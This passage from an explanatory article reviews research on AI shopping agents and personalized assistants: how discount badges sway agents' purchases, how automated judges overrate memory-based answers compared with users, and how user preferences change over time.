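Discount badges often influenced the agents more than the user's values did. Agents instructed to be frugal consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when the shop had comparable ones for less. When given a broad value, the GPT-4o agent averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Only six of the tasks had badges, so the tasks themselves could explain some of the difference, but the reduction remained after the researchers controlled for task type.

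Agents with no information about the user still bought milk and headphones from the cheapest 40% of those on offer, and they favoured items with good ratings. So if Ruth's new shopping agent buys cheap washing-up liquid, she can't conclude that it has learned she is thrifty.

These agents are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less influenced by a red badge. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) addresses what the experiment left out. After each session, its method uses the conversation and the assistant's actions to form or revise a hypothesis about the user's preference.

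### Whether people prefer the remembered version

Most of these studies use language models to judge the answers, and models may rate personalization more highly than people do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users who chose between answers written with and without memory more often chose the one without. Automated judges favoured the answers with memory more often than the users did, and GPT-5.2 predicted the users' choices correctly only 58.1% of the time.

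Giving the judge explicit criteria, such as whether the memory was relevant and whether the answer made unsupported assumptions about the person, raised this only to 59.6%. A reward model trained for the purpose reached 62.5%. These results also cast some doubt on the experiment with a shared user model described earlier, where assistants earned higher scores for using the profile, because people might have liked some of those answers less.

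A preference between two answers is still a judgement made on the spot. Ruth may find a generic cake recipe more pleasant to read than one that mentions her allergy, and be worse off for choosing it. She may also want something different in six months. *HorizonBench* (2026) has data on such changes from about 160 people, who repeatedly rated their preferences and forecast their own later ratings. Most of them worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may be more used to rating things than Ruth is.
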